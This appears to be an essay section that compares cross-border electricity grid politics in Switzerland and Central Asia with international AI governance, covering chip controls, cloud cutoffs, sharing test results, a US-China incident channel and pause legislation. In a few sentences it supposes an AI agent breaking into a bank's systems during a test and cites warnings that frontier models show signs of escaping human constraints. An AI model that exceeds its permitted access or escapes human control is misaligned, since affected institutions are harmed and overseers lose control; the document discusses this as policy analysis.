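Disconnecting Switzerland from the continental grid would not be sensible. It has 41 cross-border lines, and the grid began with a connection at Laufenburg in 1958, according to Swissgrid's *Switzerland needs the electricity agreement*. Swissgrid, the national grid operator, has promised by contract to follow the common operating rules. But the EU opens its electricity market to outside countries only by treaty, and Switzerland does not have one. The EU therefore excludes Swissgrid from most of the platforms on which operators trade balancing power, and from much of the joint planning of cross-border flows.

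Including Switzerland would make the engineering simpler, but the dispute is about sovereignty. The EU wants Switzerland to keep adopting new EU law in the markets it joins and to accept a formal procedure for settling disputes.

Suppose traders arrange to send an extra 1,000 MW from France to Germany, and 200 MW of it flows through Switzerland. If the planners left the Swiss grid out of their calculation, Swissgrid learns of the 200 MW when its lines fill up. It then has to order power plants to change their output at short notice. The volume of such orders rose 32-fold, from 17,180 MWh in 2014 to 552,069 MWh in 2024, according to Swissgrid (2025). The company calls its poor integration into European planning a major reason for the increase.

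Swissgrid is campaigning for the treaty, so its explanation calls for some caution. Growth in wind and solar power would have increased the figure anyway. Unplanned flows from abroad also very probably did not cause the problems on 20 May 2019, when part of the Swiss grid overloaded and other parts no longer met the N-1 criterion. Swissgrid's *Analysis of the grid security violation on 20 May 2019 available* (2019) instead describes unusually high exports to the north, a sudden rise in production, and a forecasting tool that left out part of the grid.

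Private contracts fill some of the gaps. *Why Switzerland needs an electricity agreement* (Just, 2024) explains that these contracts run for a year at a time, that every operator and regulator in the region has to agree to them, and that new EU legislation can override them. One such contract became urgent because of an EU rule that, from the start of 2026, requires member states to offer at least 70 percent of their grid capacity for trade with one another. The extra trade would have sent more unplanned flows through Switzerland. According to The Swiss Times' *International agreement to keep the Swiss electricity grid stable*, the operators agreed to include Switzerland in the capacity calculation and to reduce trade between, for example, France and Germany if it would overload Swiss lines.

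EU countries accepted limits on their own trade to protect the Swiss grid, even though the EU was excluding it. They had good reason to, since the failure that blacked out Italy in 2003 started on a Swiss line.

The treaty may still fail. The European Parliament approved a wider package of Swiss agreements on 25 November 2026 by 584 votes to 13, according to Le News' *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland* (2026). On 7 December the upper house of the Swiss parliament rejected the electricity agreement by 21 votes to 19. Corriere del Ticino's *Il Consiglio degli Stati boccia l'accordo con l'UE sull'elettricità* (2026) reports that it now goes to the lower house, where another rejection would end the agreement. If the lower house approves it, the upper house votes again, and a second rejection there would be final. If both houses approve it, Swissgrid expects a public vote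 to follow, probably in 2028.

Supporters in the upper house warned that Switzerland could not keep hoping for mild winters and trouble-free French nuclear plants. Opponents thought the agreement offered too few guarantees. The agreement would also open the retail market, letting households leave their local supplier. Years of exclusion have raised Switzerland's costs without persuading a majority of its senators to accept the EU's terms.

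### Central Asia's disconnections

The Soviet Union ran a single grid for Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, and used it to settle a conflict over water. Mountainous Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan want to release water through their dams in winter, when they need the electricity. The countries downstream want that water in summer for their crops, and can burn coal or gas in winter. Moscow balanced these needs until 1991, after which the region had no arbiter (New Lines Institute, 2026).

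Turkmenistan left the Central Asian power grid in 2003 to connect to Iran, according to CACI Analyst (2009). The other members kept running it with very little coordination. In 2009 the Uzbek embassy in Tajikistan complained that the grid was running on members' "word of honor" and that some were siphoning off power. Asia-Plus' *Further functioning of unified CA power grid without necessary coordination impossible* reported the embassy's statement, which also said that Kazakhstan had withdrawn twice between January and March that year.

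A leaked 2009 cable from the US Embassy in Astana records the Kazakh account. An official at KEGOC, the Kazakh grid operator, told an American diplomat that the Tajiks were "simply stealing our electricity". KEGOC had hesitated to disconnect because Kazakhstan depended on water from Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan and expected political trouble. It disconnected when the flow on its main north–south line, rated for 630 MW, approached 1,000 MW.

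That autumn Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan both announced that they would leave the shared grid. EUCAM's *Destruction of Central Asian Electricity Grid* warned that this could harm almost every country in the region, and predicted a severe energy crisis in Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan. Tajikistan was outside the grid for most of the next fifteen years. But Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan had either stayed connected or reconnected by January 2022.

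At 11:59 on 25 January, a short circuit in Uzbekistan shut down six units at one power plant, which had been producing more than 1,500 MW. Power rushed in from Kazakhstan and overloaded the lines from the country's north. KEGOC's automatic controls disconnected those lines, according to its *Regarding the causes of power outages in the southern regions of Kazakhstan* (2022). The frequency in Central Asia fell to 47 Hz, according to the website of Kazakhstan's Prime Minister.

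| | Demand cut off | Share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | 9,600 MW | All |
| Kyrgyzstan | 2,600 MW | All |
| Southern Kazakhstan | 1,800 MW | A little over half |

In 2022, Kazakh power flowed in automatically when the plant failed, without anyone deciding to take it. The three countries did not have enough reserve or spare line capacity for a loss of this size. KEGOC blamed an "unauthorised consumption" of Kazakh power, but that describes the events of 2009 better.

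Disconnection was the right response because it kept the power plants in southern Kazakhstan running. But Kyrgyzstan, which had done nothing wrong, lost its whole supply. Kazakhstan then sent both neighbors the power they needed to restart their plants. At first each country restored its grid separately, and The Diplomat (2022) pointed out that the reasons for sharing one remained. Even Tajikistan is rejoining the shared grid. Its southwest reconnected in June 2024, and the government planned to connect the north in the first half of 2026, according to Kabar's *Tajikistan to join Central Asian United Power System in 2026*.

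Need seems to predict whether rivals stay connected much better than trust does. Members of the Central Asian grid cheated one another more openly than the Baltic states and Russia did, and left more often, but most returned because they still needed water in summer and power in winter. The Baltic states will not return to the Russian grid, because they no longer need it.

### What governments can withhold from AI developers

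Grid operators have the most leverage over an applicant before they connect it. Ukrenergo wanted to be connected, so the continental operators could insist on tests first. An agreement to accept other countries' approvals of AI models could set similar entry conditions. A national regulator that wanted to join could examine several models whose faults the members already knew. If it found most of the faults, the members could accept its approvals for a trial period and repeat a sample of its tests before making the arrangement permanent.

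Against a country that is already entangled with the others, or has no wish to join them, governments have to withhold something it values.

| What governments withhold | How soon it hurts | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Weeks or months | Users download the model or hide their location |
| Advanced chips | Years, because installed chips keep working | Smuggling, rented computing abroad, domestic chips |
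| Cloud computing | Hours | Front companies, providers in other countries |
| Test results | When the next fault appears | Very little, but the fault can also harm those who kept the results secret |

Barring a model from a market puts pressure on developers that sell access through their own servers, but it has little effect on the most likely targets. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so a Chinese ban would not reduce their sales. The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, and a developer that gives its weights away loses little when a foreign government bans them.

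Suppose the EU bans a Chinese open-weight model because it helps users make a pathogen. Banks and hospitals would delete it, which would protect the public from careless businesses, but a terrorist group that had already downloaded it could keep using it. To prevent such deliberate misuse, governments would have to persuade the developer not to publish the weights, for example by agreeing in advance to exclude all its products, including its paid services, if it released a model that had failed the tests.

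Chips are harder to copy than models. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the limits several times. The effect still seems large. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

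But the controls also encourage China to build an alternative, just as fear of Russian pressure encouraged the Baltic states to build one. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that Huawei's chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Answering users' questions demands less of a chip than training a frontier model, so China is not yet independent. If it becomes independent, the United States will lose the leverage that the controls provide.

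The chip controls are also a flawed way to enforce safety rules, because they apply to a Chinese developer however carefully it tests its models and so give it no reason to test them better. Ukrenergo met its conditions because it could expect a permanent connection and more trade in return. To create a similar incentive with chips, the United States would have to offer to sell more of them to companies that let outsiders verify their safety work. Many American officials would reasonably object that the same chips could serve the Chinese military.

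Cloud computing is the closest equivalent to a power line. A provider can cut off a customer within hours and restore service just as fast, so a government could use cutoffs in proportion to a breach. Cutoffs work only on developers that rent their computing abroad, and would drive them to buy their own. As with the threat to suspend Serbia, threatening a cutoff may do more good than imposing one.

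Governments should almost never withhold test results from countries outside an agreement. When the EU left Switzerland out of its planning, the missing information made the grid less safe for the EU's own members, and the operators had to negotiate Switzerland back in. If the British institute finds that a widely used model can disable hospital software, keeping that from an outside country would leave the model's users there exposed, and an attack on one country's hospitals could easily spread to another's. Governments can deny an outsider the commercial benefits of membership and still send it safety warnings, which can leave out how the attack works.

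### The United States and China

The United States and China talked about AI more in autumn 2026 than their rivalry would suggest. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without saying which. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

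The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The reported agreement is therefore weaker than the one from November 2024, when both governments published the view that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

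"Human control" is also far from a rule that anyone could check. An officer who approves every target a system proposes, one every ten seconds, is involved in each decision but controls very little. By contrast, Continental Europe's grid rules specify how many megawatts of reserve operators must hold. The Central Asian grid relied on members to keep their promises, and by 2009 they were accusing one another of theft.

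Meanwhile both countries are restricting exports. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so a foreign safety institute could still send questions to a restricted Chinese model over the internet. It would probably need Beijing's permission to run the model on its own computers, where it could test the model much more thoroughly.

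The best argument for narrow cooperation is that it would serve each country's own interests. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese bank's systems during a test, much like the agents in the incidents of 2026. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers and must decide whether it was an accident or an attack. If the developer discovers the mistake and the US government reports it that day, with the times and server addresses involved, China can compare the report with its own records. Without a report, China might well retaliate. The United States would want the same warning about a Chinese agent.

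China's leaders may also have become more worried about AI itself. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Chinese officials who want to cooperate can now cite the essay, though it does not bind anyone.

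One argument against a channel between the United States and China is that they may not share the kind of risk that kept the Baltic and Russian operators working together. A frequency disturbance would have hit both sides within seconds, and neither could have hidden one. An AI accident in China might hurt only China, and some Americans would see that as an advantage. Either government could also use the channel to learn what the other's models can do, or to disguise a deliberate attack as a mistake. The channel would also be useless if one side didn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

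These objections are serious, but they apply mostly to ambitious agreements. A false incident report can be dangerous, but the country receiving it can check parts of it against its own logs, and would face the same uncertainty with no report. The channel will work better if the two governments settle the details before an emergency. The late Swiss warning to Italy in 2003 showed that a call alone is not enough. A usable AI channel needs a list of the events that require a call, a deadline for making it, named people on both sides and regular practice calls. The two governments could agree on these without trusting each other much.

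An agreement to slow down would be much harder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation for frontier developers that includes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such an American law would not bind Chinese developers, so how much it would disadvantage American developers depends on how far behind their Chinese rivals are.

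Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind, and an American developer has to wait 75 days twice a year. It can keep working with its older model during the wait. If the new model would double the speed of its research, those 75 days of work would have taken about 37 days with the new model, so each wait sets the developer back roughly 38 days. Two waits a year would set it back about two and a half months, and the eight-month lead would disappear in a little over three years if Chinese developers never waited. If the new model would make research five times faster, each wait would set the developer back 60 days, and the lead would last about two years.

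It would therefore probably be safe for the United States to start alone, which matters because an agreement with China might take years. But American legislators would be more likely to pass such a law, and to keep it, if they could see what Chinese developers were doing. The law could require a yearly review and let the government shorten the wait if it had good evidence that China's best models were catching up. That would also give Beijing a modest reason to adopt a similar wait, because the American one would last longer if it did.

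China and the United States would each have to trust that the other was waiting. A developer could announce that it was waiting while its new model was already writing code for the next one, and nobody outside the data center could tell. Grid operators, by contrast, can read their neighbors' flows on meters at the border. Until somebody finds a comparable way to check what a model is working on, the United States and China can exchange warnings about accidents, but neither can safely rely on the other's promise to wait.
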